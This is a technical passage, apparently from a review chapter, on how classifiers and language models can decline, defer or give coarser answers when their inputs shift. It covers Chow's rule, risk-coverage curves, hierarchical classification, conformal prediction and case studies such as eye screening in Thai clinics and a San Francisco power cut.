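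The rigid satellite encoders that Lehmann and colleagues studied look like a counterexample, because their embeddings kept much the same arrangement under corruption that ruined their accuracy. Trust is guaranteed to vanish only as $D(x)$ grows. If $D(x)$ also stays within its usual range under such corruption, trust stays high and TrustMix passes on the model's overconfident answer.

But their similarity measure, centered kernel alignment (CKA), can't establish that $D$ stayed low. CKA subtracts the average embedding before comparing, so if cloud shifted every embedding the same distance in the same direction, CKA would still be 1 while Mahalanobis distance rose. CKA is also insensitive to directions in which embeddings vary little, and Mahalanobis distance gives those directions the most weight. This could matter a great deal for satellite encoders. Lehmann and colleagues estimate that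 these encoders' clean embeddings vary along about 13 effective dimensions, compared with 31 for the photograph encoders. That leaves many directions with little variation, where a small shift would count as a large distance.

A distance check can also miss an unfamiliar input. For example, cloud over a forest can move the image's embedding in among those of pasture, where it is still close to the training data.

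None of these studies tested TrustMix on the satellite encoders, so it is unknown whether distance would have exposed their mistakes. An operator could find out before release by adding simulated cloud to labelled images and plotting $D$ and accuracy at each level of cloud. If accuracy falls while $D$ stays flat, no gate or fallback will help, and the system needs a different score or encoder.

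## Declining to answer and handing over

A system can withhold a doubtful prediction, rather than blend it with a default, and pass the input to a fallback such as an analyst. In selective prediction, a model answers some inputs and declines the rest. This helps only if the model would be wrong more often on the inputs it declines than on those it answers, and if the fallback can handle the declined inputs.

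### Chow's rule

C. K. Chow published the best rule for declining in 1957, in a paper on machines that recognise characters. Suppose a wrong answer costs 1, a right answer costs nothing and declining costs $\lambda$. If $p_k(x)$ is the true probability that input $x$ belongs to class $k$, answering "class $k$" has an expected cost of $1 - p_k(x)$, so the cheapest answer is the most probable class. Declining is cheaper still when

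$$1 - \max_k p_k(x) > \lambda, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad \max_k p_k(x) < 1 - \lambda$$

The average loss over many inputs is the average of their individual losses, so a rule that takes the lower-loss action on every input has the lowest possible average loss.

Under the earlier scoring scheme of +1, −4 and 0, declining scores 1 point less than a right answer, and a mistake scores 5 points less. The ratio of these losses gives $\lambda = 1/5$ and the same threshold of 0.8 as before.

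Santillana points out that using a threshold of 0.5 means treating a declined input as half as bad as a mistake. If some mistakes are worse than others, the most probable class may not be the best answer. For example, if missing an attack on a computer network is ten times as bad as raising a false alarm, the system should raise an alarm whenever the probability of an attack exceeds 1/11, or about 0.09.

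Chow's proof requires the true probabilities, and a network provides only estimates. If the estimates are too high but rank the inputs correctly, engineers can compensate by moving the threshold. If the ranking is wrong, the system will accept some inputs it should decline or decline some it should accept, wherever the threshold is set.

### Risk-coverage curves

Coverage is the share of inputs that a system answers, and selective risk is the error rate among those answers. A risk-coverage curve plots these two values at each threshold for answering. *ShiftGuard* (Gogulapati, 2026) leaves the risk undefined when a system declines every input, instead of recording it as zero.

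The best possible curve depends on the model's overall accuracy $a$. Out of $n$ inputs, the model gets $an$ right. If the system answers a share $c$ that is no larger than $a$, a perfect ranking could fill that share entirely with right answers. If $c$ is larger, the system must accept some mistakes, and the best it can do is include all $an$ right answers among the $cn$ that it gives. The highest possible accuracy is therefore

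$$\min\left(1, \frac{a}{c}\right)$$

Suppose a satellite classifier labels ten hazy images, and engineers rank the labels from most to least confident. The labels at ranks 2, 5, 7 and 9 are wrong, so overall accuracy is 60%.

| Images answered | Right | Accuracy | Best possible accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1 | 1 | 100% | 100% |
| Top 2 | 1 | 50% | 100% |
| Top 4 | 3 | 75% | 100% |
| Top 6 | 4 | 67% | 100% |
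| Top 8 | 5 | 62.5% | 75% |
| All 10 | 6 | 60% | 60% |

Declining the last two images removes one mistake and one right answer, which raises accuracy by only 2.5 percentage points. With a perfect ranking, declining two images would have removed two mistakes and raised accuracy by 15 points.

With the usual scoring, answering all ten images scores 6 − 16 = −10 points, and answering the top eight scores 5 − 12 = −7. With a perfect ranking, the model could accept only its six right answers and score 6. Its answers are the same under either ranking, so the whole difference comes from the order of its confidences.

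### Why classifiers miss the bound

In *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, Rabanser and Papernot (2025) study the gap between a classifier's accuracy at each coverage and this upper limit. The average of this gap over all coverages is the excess-error measure that Lehmann and colleagues used on satellite models.

Rabanser and Papernot trace the gap to five causes. Some images are ambiguous for any model, such as young wheat that looks like grass. The model may be too simple for the task. Its confidence scores may rank inputs in the wrong order. With few labelled test images, estimates of the threshold and the accuracy are noisy. Imperfect optimisation and distribution shift also add to the gap.

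Rabanser and Papernot acknowledge that these causes overlap. The upper limit accounts for the model's own accuracy, so if every image had one certain correct label, the whole gap would come from bad ranking. A weak model could still have a larger gap than a strong one, because it makes more mistakes and may rank them badly.

Better calibration does little to improve ranking. In tests on CIFAR-100 with three networks of different sizes, temperature scaling lowered expected calibration error (ECE) but left the gap largely unchanged. Ensembles of five networks reduced the gap most, because averaging can change an image's rank.

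Temperature scaling can slightly change how images rank by confidence when there are more than two classes. Suppose one image has logits of 4, 0 and −20 and another has logits of 5, 0 and 0. Their confidences are 0.982 and 0.987, so the second image ranks higher. Dividing the logits by 2 changes the confidences to 0.88 and 0.86, and the first image now ranks higher. But temperature scaling divides every image's logits by the same number, so it can't use anything in the embeddings that might distinguish a mistake from a right answer.

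To test whether the ranking could be improved, engineers can train a second model to predict from each input whether the classifier will be right. If the second model identifies mistakes better than the classifier's own confidence does, the confidence is missing useful information. But this test needs labelled data, and a good result on clear images is weak evidence of a good result on hazy ones.

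In Rabanser and Papernot's experiments, distribution shift widened the gap between a classifier's accuracy at a given coverage and the limit for that coverage. The gap grew as they distorted a simple two-dimensional dataset more strongly and as they used more severely corrupted CIFAR-10 photographs. Moving to an unfamiliar hospital's tissue images in Camelyon17 also contributed to the gap. This shows that the problem isn't confined to artificial shifts, though one change of hospital can't establish a trend.

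### Fixed thresholds after a shift

Engineers can calculate a statistical upper limit on the error rate for a threshold chosen before deployment. They apply the threshold to labelled calibration data and count the mistakes among the accepted answers. If 59 accepted answers contain no mistakes, they can be 95% confident that the true error rate is below 5%, because a rate of 5% would produce 59 right answers in a row with a probability of only $0.95^{59}$, or about 0.048.

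Trying many thresholds requires a stricter standard, since one of them might pass by luck. Gogulapati corrected for 315 combinations of score, threshold and amount of calibration data. Under that correction, even a threshold that lets through no wrong answers needs 171 accepted answers to certify an error rate of at most 5%.

With 1,000 calibration images, a threshold based on entropy accepted 85% of CIFAR-10 test images with an error rate of 2.05%, compared with 7.1% when the classifier answered for every image. With 250 calibration images, a score based on embedding distance could not certify the 5% target. These certificates hold only if future images come from the same population as the calibration images. Gogulapati did not test *ShiftGuard* on shifted data, despite its name, and makes no claim about shift.

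Müller, Radev and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Competence Regions in Domain Generalization*, applied nine out-of-distribution (OOD) scores to nine classifiers on 32 tasks in which the test images came from a new domain. In one example, a classifier trained on photographs, paintings and sketches had to label cartoons. Among the cartoons shown in the paper, it correctly labelled all nine with the lowest scores and two of the nine with the highest.

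Accuracy generally fell as the scores for unfamiliarity rose, so declining unfamiliar images helped. Müller and colleagues also set a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images and found it useful for most of the shifts. In some domains, though, the gain in accuracy was too small to justify the number of images the system declined. Classifiers trained to be robust to new domains were no more accurate on the accepted images than an ordinary classifier.

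#### Saturated confidence

Santillana's network-security models show how completely a fixed threshold can fail. Each model was trained without one family of attacks and was supposed to decline attacks from that family when its highest class probability fell below the threshold. The next table gives averages over the families left out.

| Benchmark | Threshold | Attacks declined | Attacks assigned to the wrong attack family |
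|---|---|---|---|
| UNSW-NB15 | 0.5 | 37.5% | 55.0% |
| UNSW-NB15 | 0.99 | 97.3% | 0.66% |
| CIC-IDS2017 | 0.5 | about 0% | 5.5% |
| CIC-IDS2017 | 0.99 | 17.8% | not given |

On UNSW-NB15, an operator could choose between declining to answer on more attacks and mislabelling more of them. An operator had no good choice on CIC-IDS2017, because the model labelled about 94% of the unseen attacks as normal traffic with confidence close to 1. The median confidence was at least 0.999 for five of the seven attack families left out of training.

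The average for CIC-IDS2017 is rough because two of its seven families had only one and five test examples. However, the largest family, with over 57,000, had the same problem at a threshold of 0.5. Rescaling these confidences afterwards could lower them, but it couldn't recover a ranking the model had lost by giving nearly every input the same value. Santillana improved the results on UNSW-NB15 with an active method, retraining on labelled examples of the new attacks.

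#### Removing frames from a video

A fixed threshold did better in *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (Ortiz, 2026). The study tested Gemini 2.0 Flash on 300 multiple-choice questions about short videos, first with up to 18 frames from each video and then with six. The model gave a confidence score with each answer, and the system withheld any answer that scored below 0.71.

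| Frames | Error, answering nearly everything | Coverage at 0.71 | Error at 0.71 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 18 | 23.6% | 63.7% | 9.4% |
| 6 | 27.4% | 53.7% | 9.3% |

Ortiz interprets this as a failure because the model lost two-thirds of its evidence while its average reported confidence fell by only about 3%. But many questions need only a frame or two, and the overall error rate rose by less than four percentage points, so a calibrated model's confidence should fall only slightly. The system also answered fewer questions and kept the same error rate among those it answered, which is close to what graceful degradation requires. However, only 161 answers were accepted in the six-frame test, so the true error rate for accepted answers could easily be a few points higher or lower.

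Ortiz has stronger evidence against a different signal, the confidence he calculated from the probabilities that the model assigned to the letters A to E. When he supplied only the first half of each video, accuracy fell from 82.4% to 77.3%, but average confidence fell only from 0.871 to 0.861. An engineer's choice between the two signals would therefore matter a great deal here, although both came from the same model.

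#### Preparing for shift in advance

Engineers can also calibrate on examples of shift and hope that later shifts are similar. Saeed, Kumar and colleagues (2026) did this in *SHIFT-JEV* for small language models that choose from a fixed list of options. They trained a simple model on familiar tasks, and on two other tasks as stand-ins for shift, to predict mistakes from signals such as entropy. They then certified a threshold for a 10% error rate and tested it in new conditions, including unfamiliar subjects, reworded options and lists without the right answer.

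The system exceeded the target in three to five of 27 tests, compared with five to 15 for a threshold on the highest probability, certified in the same way. The system's result is encouraging because such a certificate allows failure 10% of the time, or in about three of 27 tests, even when the data have not shifted. But Saeed and colleagues state that no guarantee is possible for unseen shifts.

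They also left distance from the training data out of the model that predicts mistakes. From only two stand-in tasks, the predictor had learned that answers on distant inputs tend to be wrong. This was true of some later shifts but not of others, such as an easy task with new classes.

### What theory can guarantee

A stronger guarantee is possible if the system may decline to answer and can see the shifted inputs, without their labels, before it answers. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) gives an algorithm that takes labelled training examples and a set of unlabelled test examples. The test examples can be arbitrary, even chosen by an adversary who knows the algorithm. The algorithm guarantees a low error rate on the test examples and a low rate of declining inputs from the training distribution.

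A simple problem shows why the unlabelled examples are necessary. Suppose a system must learn which numbers between 0 and 1 are labelled "yes". Its designers know only that these numbers form a single interval. They give it 1,000 numbers, all labelled "no".

The interval could still lie in any gap between neighbouring examples. If a shift moved all later numbers into the gap containing the interval, a system that always answered "no" would be wrong every time. Without seeing the later numbers, the system could rule this out only by declining to answer for everything except exact repeats of its training examples.

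Seeing the later numbers solves the problem. If they are spread over many gaps, the system can safely answer "no" to all of them, because the hidden interval can contain only a few. If they are concentrated in one gap, the system declines to answer for numbers in that gap. It still declines few familiar inputs, since typically only about one in a thousand numbers from the training distribution falls there.

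*Theoretical Foundations of Adversarially Robust Learning* (2023) concludes that learning with arbitrary test examples generally requires both the freedom to decline and access to the unlabelled examples. The main result of Goldwasser and colleagues also assumes that the correct labels follow the same rule before and after the shift, and that this rule comes from a known class of limited complexity. The result could cover a hazy forest but not a lake, because none of the classifier's labels is correct for a lake.

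The guarantee doesn't limit how many shifted inputs the system declines, so it could decline every hazy image and still satisfy the theorem. The method needs no new labels, but it is active by the criterion given earlier because its decision about one image depends on the other images that arrive. A system that doesn't change after release can't use this result to handle an unexpected shift.

### Language models that decline in words

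A language model can decline by writing "I don't know", asking for missing information or pointing out a false assumption. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that common tests discourage all three. If a right answer scores 1 and everything else scores 0, guessing is the best strategy however uncertain the model is, because even a guess with a 1% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.01, while "I don't know" scores 0.

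"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit, but possibly less than it gave a fair answer containing false statements. A developer who trains or selects models for high scores on such tests would reward guessing.

Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence target $t$ in the question and subtracting $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. By Chow's rule, answering then raises the expected score only when the chance of being right exceeds $t$. A target of 0.8 gives the familiar penalty of four points. (The paper lists a penalty of 2 for a target of 0.75, but its formula gives 3.) They want existing benchmarks to adopt these penalties, because a few separate tests of honesty would have little influence while many others reward guessing.

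This is an argument about incentives and does not measure how much of the problem the scoring causes. Kalai and colleagues also describe errors that arise earlier, in pretraining. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, for example, their theory predicts that a pretrained model will invent at least 20% of birthdays. The experiments by Kang and colleagues, in which models declined more often when declining lost them less reward, suggest that changing the rewards would help.

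#### Questions without an answer

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets containing over 35,000 questions that a model should not answer directly. Some had no known answer, some relied on a false premise, and others left out necessary information. For example, one question about a dog's dose of medicine gave the dose per kilogram but not the dog's weight.

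Model size had almost no effect on how often the models declined unanswerable questions. Extra training for step-by-step reasoning made two models decline 24% less often, on average, than the models they were built from. They did worse even on mathematics, the subject of much of their training, and often invented facts that the questions left out. Raising the limit on how long one of them could reason improved its accuracy on answerable problems but did not make it decline more often, and sometimes made it decline less.

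The models' written reasoning often contained doubts that were missing from the final answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly reports that reasoning models internally represented whether a problem was solvable but failed to decline the unsolvable ones. This suggests that part of the problem is that models fail to act on their uncertainty. A system prompt describing when to decline improved the results without greatly increasing unnecessary refusals, though Kirichenko and colleagues doubt that it fixes the underlying reasoning.

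The benchmark covers more than distribution shift. For example, a question with a missing number may be unanswerable for anyone, even if it resembles the training data. The models tested included GPT-4o, o1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which developers have since replaced, so the scores are poor evidence about the newest systems.

More recent results suggest that a model's choice of words is still a weak warning that its answer may be wrong. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) reports that models, without being asked to hedge, hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones.

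These percentages imply that about 44% of all the answers were wrong. If an operator declined every hedged answer, coverage would fall to about 83%, and 40% of the remaining answers would still be wrong. Declining the same number of answers, all of them wrong, would have reduced that error rate to about 33%.

In *Wrong with Confidence*, some of the questions put to models omitted the person or thing they referred to. The models gave 471 answers to these questions, and only 27 of them first stated an assumption or noted that something was missing. The models hedged their wrong answers to these questions about as often as their wrong answers to complete ones.

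### A person, a simpler rule or a safe stop

Suppose a satellite classifier declines to label 100 images, 20 of which it would have labelled correctly. The system could send them to an analyst, who would label 95 correctly, with a quarter of a point deducted per image. It could instead copy each label from last year's map, with no deduction, and get 85 right if the land has hardly changed. It could also leave the images unlabelled. The usual scoring gives the following results.

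| Response to the 100 images | Right | Wrong | Cost of the analyst | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier's own label | 20 | 80 | 0 | −300 |
| Analyst | 95 | 5 | 25 | 50 |
| Last year's map, little change | 85 | 15 | 0 | 25 |
| Last year's map, after a flood | 50 | 50 | 0 | −150 |
| No label | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A person is the most flexible fallback, because an analyst can recognise a lake even if the classifier has no category for lakes. But people are slow and expensive, and when clouds cover the whole image, an analyst has no more information than the classifier.

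A simpler rule works instantly and on any number of images, but the event that made the classifier unreliable may also have made the rule wrong. A flood, for example, changes how the land looks and makes last year's map less accurate.

Leaving an image unlabelled can score zero, neither a gain nor a loss, only because nobody needs the label urgently. When a machine is already moving or a patient is waiting for a diagnosis, doing nothing can cause harm. Designers therefore have to check whether the fallback state is safe under the conditions that trigger it.

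#### When every input changes at once

Suppose the system receives 10,000 images a day and declines an average of 5% of them, sending about 500 to analysts who can handle 600. If it declined each image independently of the others, the daily number would have a standard deviation of about 22, so it would almost never exceed 600.

Haze over the whole region breaks this assumption, because it affects all the images at once. If the system declines 60%, the analysts receive 6,000 images a day and the backlog grows by 5,400 each day. After three hazy days it reaches 16,200. When the sky clears, the analysts can work through only 100 old images a day on top of the new ones, so clearing the backlog takes 162 days.

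Hiring enough analysts to prevent this would leave most of them idle on ordinary days. The operator could instead limit how many images they receive, for example by having the classifier decline only the 6% it is least confident about each day. The classifier would then have to label the other 5,400 doubtful images itself. A daily quota is also an active method by the earlier criterion.

Chow's rule makes the difficulty worse. As the queue gets longer, declining does more harm, so the threshold for answering should fall. If delay raised the penalty for declining from zero to three points, the threshold would drop from 0.8 to 0.2. In haze, the system would then rely more on its confidence when that confidence is least trustworthy.

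A better plan is to decide in advance what happens when the queue is full. The analysts could take only the images from areas where people are at risk, while the system marks the rest as unknown. The share of images the system declines is also a useful alarm, since a jump from 5% to 60% in one day is strong evidence that something has changed.

#### Eye screening in Thai clinics

In 2020, Beede and colleagues described how clinics in Thailand used a Google system to screen patients for diabetic retinopathy, a complication of diabetes that can cause blindness. Nurses photographed the backs of patients' eyes for the system to analyze. It rejected poor-quality photographs to reduce the risk of a wrong diagnosis.

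In the first six months, the system rejected 21% of 1,838 photographs. Many of these rejections occurred because most of the clinics had no room that staff could darken properly. A clinic with bad lighting therefore had many of its photographs rejected.

When the system rejected a photograph, the patient was referred to a specialist, often at another site and on another day. Some patients faced a long journey or lost wages, and nurses were frustrated when the system rejected photographs that looked clear enough to them. Measuring accuracy only on the accepted photographs would miss these problems. Better lighting could have reduced the rejections without any change to the model or its threshold.

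#### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights across a large part of San Francisco. Waymo's driverless cars treat an unlit signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request confirmation from remote staff before proceeding. Waymo says its cars crossed more than 7,000 unlit signals that day. But requests rose sharply, staff fell behind, and cars waiting for a reply added to the congestion.

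Each request might have been sensible for a single broken light, but the power cut produced many at once, and the staff serving as the fallback became the bottleneck. A stationary car may be safe for its passengers, but several stopped at a busy junction can block everyone else. Waymo said it would give its cars information about power cuts so that they could proceed more decisively. This replaces some requests to staff with a simpler rule, which works for any number of cars at once but has to be based on the correct meaning of an unlit signal.

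## Giving a coarser answer or a set of answers

When a system declines an image, the analyst has to start from scratch, even if the classifier had ruled out most of the possible answers. The system can instead give whatever part of the answer the classifier's probabilities support. Dymond calls this a compromise between the other passive approaches. His example is a model that fails to recognise a pigeon but can still report that it is a bird.

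Suppose a classifier sorts photographs into five kinds of animal. For one photograph it gives pigeon a probability of 0.35, gull 0.30, sparrow 0.20, cat 0.10 and dog 0.05. None of these reaches a threshold of 0.8, so a selective classifier would decline to answer. But pigeons, gulls and sparrows are all birds, so the probability of "bird" is 0.35 + 0.30 + 0.20 = 0.85, and a system that allows coarser answers can answer "bird". With a threshold of 0.9, it would have to answer "animal".

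A model can give a coarser answer through hierarchical classification, which needs a tree of classes with specific classes at the bottom and broader categories above them. The probability of a broader category is the sum of the probabilities of the specific classes under it, and adding these up requires no retraining.

### Accuracy against specificity

A broad answer is right at least as often as any narrower answer it contains, so accuracy alone would favour the vaguest answer available. Deng, Krause and colleagues (2012), in *Hedging Your Bets*, point out that a system could always be right by labelling everything "entity". They therefore reward a right answer for the information it gives:

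$$r_v = \log_2 \frac{N}{n_v}$$

Here $N$ is the number of specific classes and $n_v$ is the number that answer $v$ leaves open. With five animals, a correct answer of "pigeon" earns 2.32 bits, "bird" earns 0.74, and "animal" earns nothing, as does any wrong answer. The aim is to maximize the average reward while keeping accuracy above a chosen target.

Their algorithm, DARTS, adds a bonus $\lambda$ to the reward for every right answer, however vague. It picks the answer with the highest value of $(r_v + \lambda)\,p_v$, where $r_v$ is the answer's original reward and $p_v$ is its probability. A larger bonus favours safer answers. For the photograph above, DARTS chooses "pigeon" if $\lambda$ is below 0.37, "bird" if it is between 0.37 and about 4.2, and "animal" above that. Engineers search for the value of $\lambda$ that just meets the accuracy target on held-out images, then keep that value.

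On 1,000 ImageNet classes, an ordinary classifier of the time labeled about 42% of images correctly. With a target of 90% accuracy, DARTS named a specific class for 28% of images, gave an intermediate category for 55% and gave the broadest category, "entity", for 17%. On a smaller set of 57 classes, its average answer at 90% accuracy was about as informative as a category containing 15 classes. Today's classifiers are much more accurate, so they would need to give broader answers less often on familiar images.

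*Hierarchical Selective Classification* (Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv, 2024) uses a simpler rule called Climbing. The system starts at the most probable class and moves up the tree until it reaches a category that meets the threshold. An alternative is to choose the most specific category anywhere in the tree that meets the threshold.

The two rules can disagree. For example, if the probabilities are 0.40 for cat, 0.25 for pigeon, 0.20 for gull and 0.15 for sparrow, both rules answer "cat" at a threshold of 0.35. At 0.55, the alternative switches to "bird", which has a probability of 0.60, while Climbing goes from cat to mammal to animal. If the photograph shows a cat, raising the threshold has made the alternative's answer wrong. Climbing can't go from a right answer to a wrong one, because it only replaces an answer with a broader one that contains it, though its answer may be vaguer.

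Goren and colleagues tested both rules on 1,115 ImageNet classifiers. They measured the area under a risk-coverage curve, with coverage adjusted to give more credit to specific answers. Compared with declining to answer, climbing improved this measure by about 15% on average, and the alternative rule improved it by about 7%. One large classifier had an error rate of 13% when it always named a specific class. A threshold of 0.77 reduced this to 4% while keeping 80% of the maximum information. The test images came from the same distribution as the training images.

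### Training a network at several levels

In *Nested Learning for Multi-Granular Tasks*, Achddou, Di Martino and Sapiro (2020) train a network to predict coarse labels directly, rather than summing probabilities from a network trained only to tell specific classes apart. Their network first predicts a coarse label from a compact set of features. Later layers combine those features with more detail from the image to predict a middle label and then a fine one. Training follows the same order, so engineers can also train it on images that have only coarse labels.

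Each level has its own calibrated confidence, and a further calculation makes the levels consistent. Suppose the fine output gives the original five probabilities, with 0.35 for pigeon and 0.85 for all birds combined, but the coarse output gives "bird" 0.95. According to the fine output, the probability that a bird is a pigeon is 0.35/0.85, or 0.41. Multiplying this by 0.95 gives pigeon a revised probability of 0.39.

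Without such a step, separate predictions can contradict each other. In an example from *Visually Consistent Hierarchical Image Classification* (2024), CLIP, a model that connects images with text, labelled a picture of a monitor "equipment" at the coarse level and "miniskirt" at the fine level.

Achddou and colleagues distorted CIFAR-10 photographs with an effect like air turbulence, at four strengths. The next table gives the nested network's accuracy and average confidence on the original photographs and on the most strongly distorted ones.

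| Level | Accuracy, original | Confidence, original | Accuracy, distorted | Confidence, distorted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse | 96.5% | 96.7% | 78.2% | 90.6% |
| Middle | 85.2% | 85.0% | 43.9% | 69.7% |
| Fine | 77.4% | 77.7% | 29.1% | 57.7% |

Accuracy fell by 18 percentage points for the coarse answers and 48 for the fine ones, so falling back to a coarse label preserved much of the network's usefulness. Part of the difference is because a coarse question has fewer possible answers, which makes a lucky guess more likely. The network was also overconfident at every level. Its average confidence in the coarse answers was about 91%, but more than a fifth of them were wrong.

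An ordinary network trained on the same number of finely labelled images had almost the same accuracy as the nested network on the distorted photographs (77.0% coarse and 28.4% fine), but its average confidence in its fine answers was 73.4%. Nested training therefore did more to make confidence realistic than to improve accuracy. The nested network was also trained on extra images with coarse and middle labels.

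Dymond objects that Achddou and colleagues did not test whether their networks could find the nearest parent category for out-of-distribution samples. This is true for new classes, but they did test distorted photographs, which are a form of covariate shift.

### Adding up overconfident probabilities

The summed probability of several related classes is reliable if the model's errors only shift probability among those classes. Suppose that, among photographs with the original five probabilities, 20% actually show pigeons, 40% gulls and 25% sparrows. All three estimates are wrong, but the errors cancel, so the total of 85% for birds is still correct.

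If the true shares are 25%, 22% and 15%, the overestimates add up. "Bird" is then right 62% of the time instead of the estimated 85%, but it still passes a threshold of 0.8.

Goren and colleagues apply temperature scaling before adding the probabilities. Temperature scaling is weak under shift, and raising the temperature also favours categories with many members. At a very high temperature, each of the five animals would have a probability of 0.2, so "bird" would get 0.6 merely because three of the five are birds. If 850 of a classifier's 1,000 classes were animals, an even spread of probability would give "animal" 0.85 even for a photograph of a teapot.

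### Species missing from training

The system can give a correct coarser answer for an unseen species only if the classifier assigns most of the probability to the species' relatives, without any single relative meeting the threshold. If a classifier with no heron class sees a heron and assigns 0.95 probability to "gull", the system answers "gull", although "bird" would have been correct.

Wallin, Kahl and Hammarstrand (2025) tested this in *ProHOC* by removing classes from three datasets before training. The right answer for an image of a removed class was its closest remaining category in the tree. They first gave the model the correct level of the tree, so it only had to choose among the categories at that level. In this setting, they compared summed probabilities with a separate network trained for each level. They then tested a system that had to choose the level itself.

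| Dataset | Summed probabilities, level supplied | Separate networks, level supplied | ProHOC, level not supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet subset | 68.5% | 70.1% | 30.3% |
| Plants and animals | 73.6% | 76.5% | 35.6% |
| Aircraft | 50.3% | 67.3% | 22.7% |

The last column gives every category equal weight, so it isn't strictly comparable with the others. Even when the level was supplied, between about a quarter and a half of the summed answers were wrong, and choosing the level was harder still.

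ProHOC adds an "unknown kind" option to every category. The option's score is the probability that falls outside the category plus the entropy among the category's members. For the original photograph, 0.15 falls outside "bird" and the entropy among the three birds is 1.07, so the score is 1.22. The three birds' probabilities add up to 0.85. Given that the animal is a bird, "unknown kind of bird" therefore has a probability of 1.22 / (1.22 + 0.85) = 0.59, compared with 0.17 for pigeon.

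This caution reduces accuracy on familiar classes, for example from 79.7% to 62.5% on the ImageNet subset. However, the figures for unseen classes understate how often ProHOC's answers were true, because the test counts "animal" as a mistake when the right category is "bird", even though "animal" is true but less specific. Another measure of error is the number of steps in the tree between the answer and the right category. On unseen plants and animals, this averaged 2.23 when the system always named a specific class, and fell to 1.10 with ProHOC.

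A tree also helps only if related classes look alike. Wallin and colleagues had to rearrange the ImageNet tree because it placed computer keyboards nine steps from laptops.

A system can fail to give a coarser answer even for classes that were in its training data. Mohammad and Younis (2026), in *Arbor*, study what happens when some classes have only coarse labels. In their example, images of bulk carriers are labeled only "cargo ship", while some container ships are labeled "container ship". The usual training loss rewards the total probability of all cargo ships and gives no reward for leaving the type open. The classifier therefore assigns the probability to the types that have their own labels, and calls a bulk carrier a container ship.

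Mohammad and Younis applied the method of Goren and colleagues to classifiers trained in this way. Across five datasets, the method gave the correct coarse label to only 6% to 34% of images from classes like the bulk carrier. These results depend partly on the threshold, which they set so that most answers on familiar classes would be specific.

Mohammad and Younis's own method, Arbor, learns how much of a category's probability to reserve for an unnamed type within it. This raised the range to 68–85%, but Arbor also gave less specific answers for familiar classes. It has to be given the categories that contain an unnamed type, and they say it still mistakes a class missing from the tree for one of that class's relatives.

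### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction returns a set of labels chosen to contain the right one with a specified probability.

1. Engineers set aside $n$ labelled examples that played no part in training.
2. They give each example a score, which is one minus the model's probability for the correct label.
3. They sort the scores from lowest to highest and take the one in position $k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$ as the cut-off $q$. Here $\alpha$ is the acceptable rate of misses, and the brackets mean rounding up.
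4. For a new input, the system returns every label whose probability is at least $1 - q$.

With 19 examples and a target of 90%, $k$ is 20 × 0.9 = 18, so the cut-off is the 18th smallest score. If that score is 0.72, the set contains every label with a probability of at least 0.28. For the original photograph, those labels are pigeon and gull.

The calculation works because, if the new example comes from the same source as the other 19, its score is equally likely to fall in any of the 20 positions in the combined order. The set contains the right label if the score is in one of the lowest 18 positions, which has a probability of 18/20. In general, with $C(x)$ as the set for input $x$,

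$$\Pr\bigl(y \in C(x)\bigr) \geq 1 - \alpha$$

Coverage here means the probability that the set contains the right label, whereas in selective prediction it means the share of inputs answered. The guarantee holds even when the model's probabilities are inaccurate, because a poor model produces larger sets. It requires exchangeability, meaning that the calibration examples and the new one are equally likely to arrive in any order. Independent draws from a single distribution meet this condition.

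The 90% is also an average over possible calibration sets. With only 19 examples, there is about an 8% chance that the cut-off's true coverage is below 80%. A thousand examples would make coverage that low extremely unlikely.

Goren and colleagues use the same formula to set a threshold for Climbing. Each example's score is the lowest threshold at which the system's answer would have been right. With 19 examples and a 90% target, they would again take the 18th smallest score. In tests with 5,000 calibration images and a 95% target, accuracy differed from the target by an average of 0.02 percentage points, compared with 0.69 for DARTS.

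The set {pigeon, gull} is more specific than "bird", but conformal prediction could also return {pigeon, cat}, which may be hard to act on. Limiting the sets to categories in a tree makes them easier to interpret.

### How the guarantee fails under shift

Suppose 10% of a satellite classifier's calibration images are hazy, and the cut-off produces sets that contain the right label for 97% of clear images but only 27% of hazy ones. Average coverage is then 0.9 × 0.97 + 0.1 × 0.27 = 0.90, as guaranteed. If half the images after release are hazy, coverage falls to 62%.

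The sets may not get larger when this happens. If an overconfident classifier gives "pasture" a probability of 0.97 for a hazy forest, the system returns only "pasture", which looks like a precise answer. For a lake, coverage is zero at any cut-off because none of the nine labels is correct.

The calibration scores contain no information about how common haze will become, so a repair has to get that information from somewhere else. In *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019), Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues weight each calibration example by how much more common such inputs are in the new data:

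$$w(x) = \frac{p_{\text{new}}(x)}{p_{\text{old}}(x)}$$

In the satellite example, each hazy image gets a weight of 0.5/0.1 = 5 and each clear one a weight of 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56. The hazy images' high scores then count for more, which raises the cut-off and enlarges the sets.

Engineers can estimate these weights from unlabelled new images. The method is passive only if they collect the images and fix the weights before release. Weighting also needs some calibration images that resemble the new ones. It assumes covariate shift, so it can't help with lakes.

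*Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (Gibbs and Candès, 2021) uses labels that arrive after each answer. It updates the working miss rate $\alpha_t$ by

$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma(\alpha - \text{err}_t)$$

where $\text{err}_t$ is 1 if the last set missed the right label and 0 otherwise, and $\gamma$ controls the size of each change. With $\alpha$ at 0.1 and $\gamma$ at 0.01, a miss lowers the working rate by 0.009, which makes later sets larger, and a success raises it by 0.001. These changes balance when one set in ten misses. The long-run miss rate therefore approaches 10% even if the data keep shifting, but the first hazy images may still have poor coverage. The method is active, and it is of little use to a rescue team that never learns the right labels.

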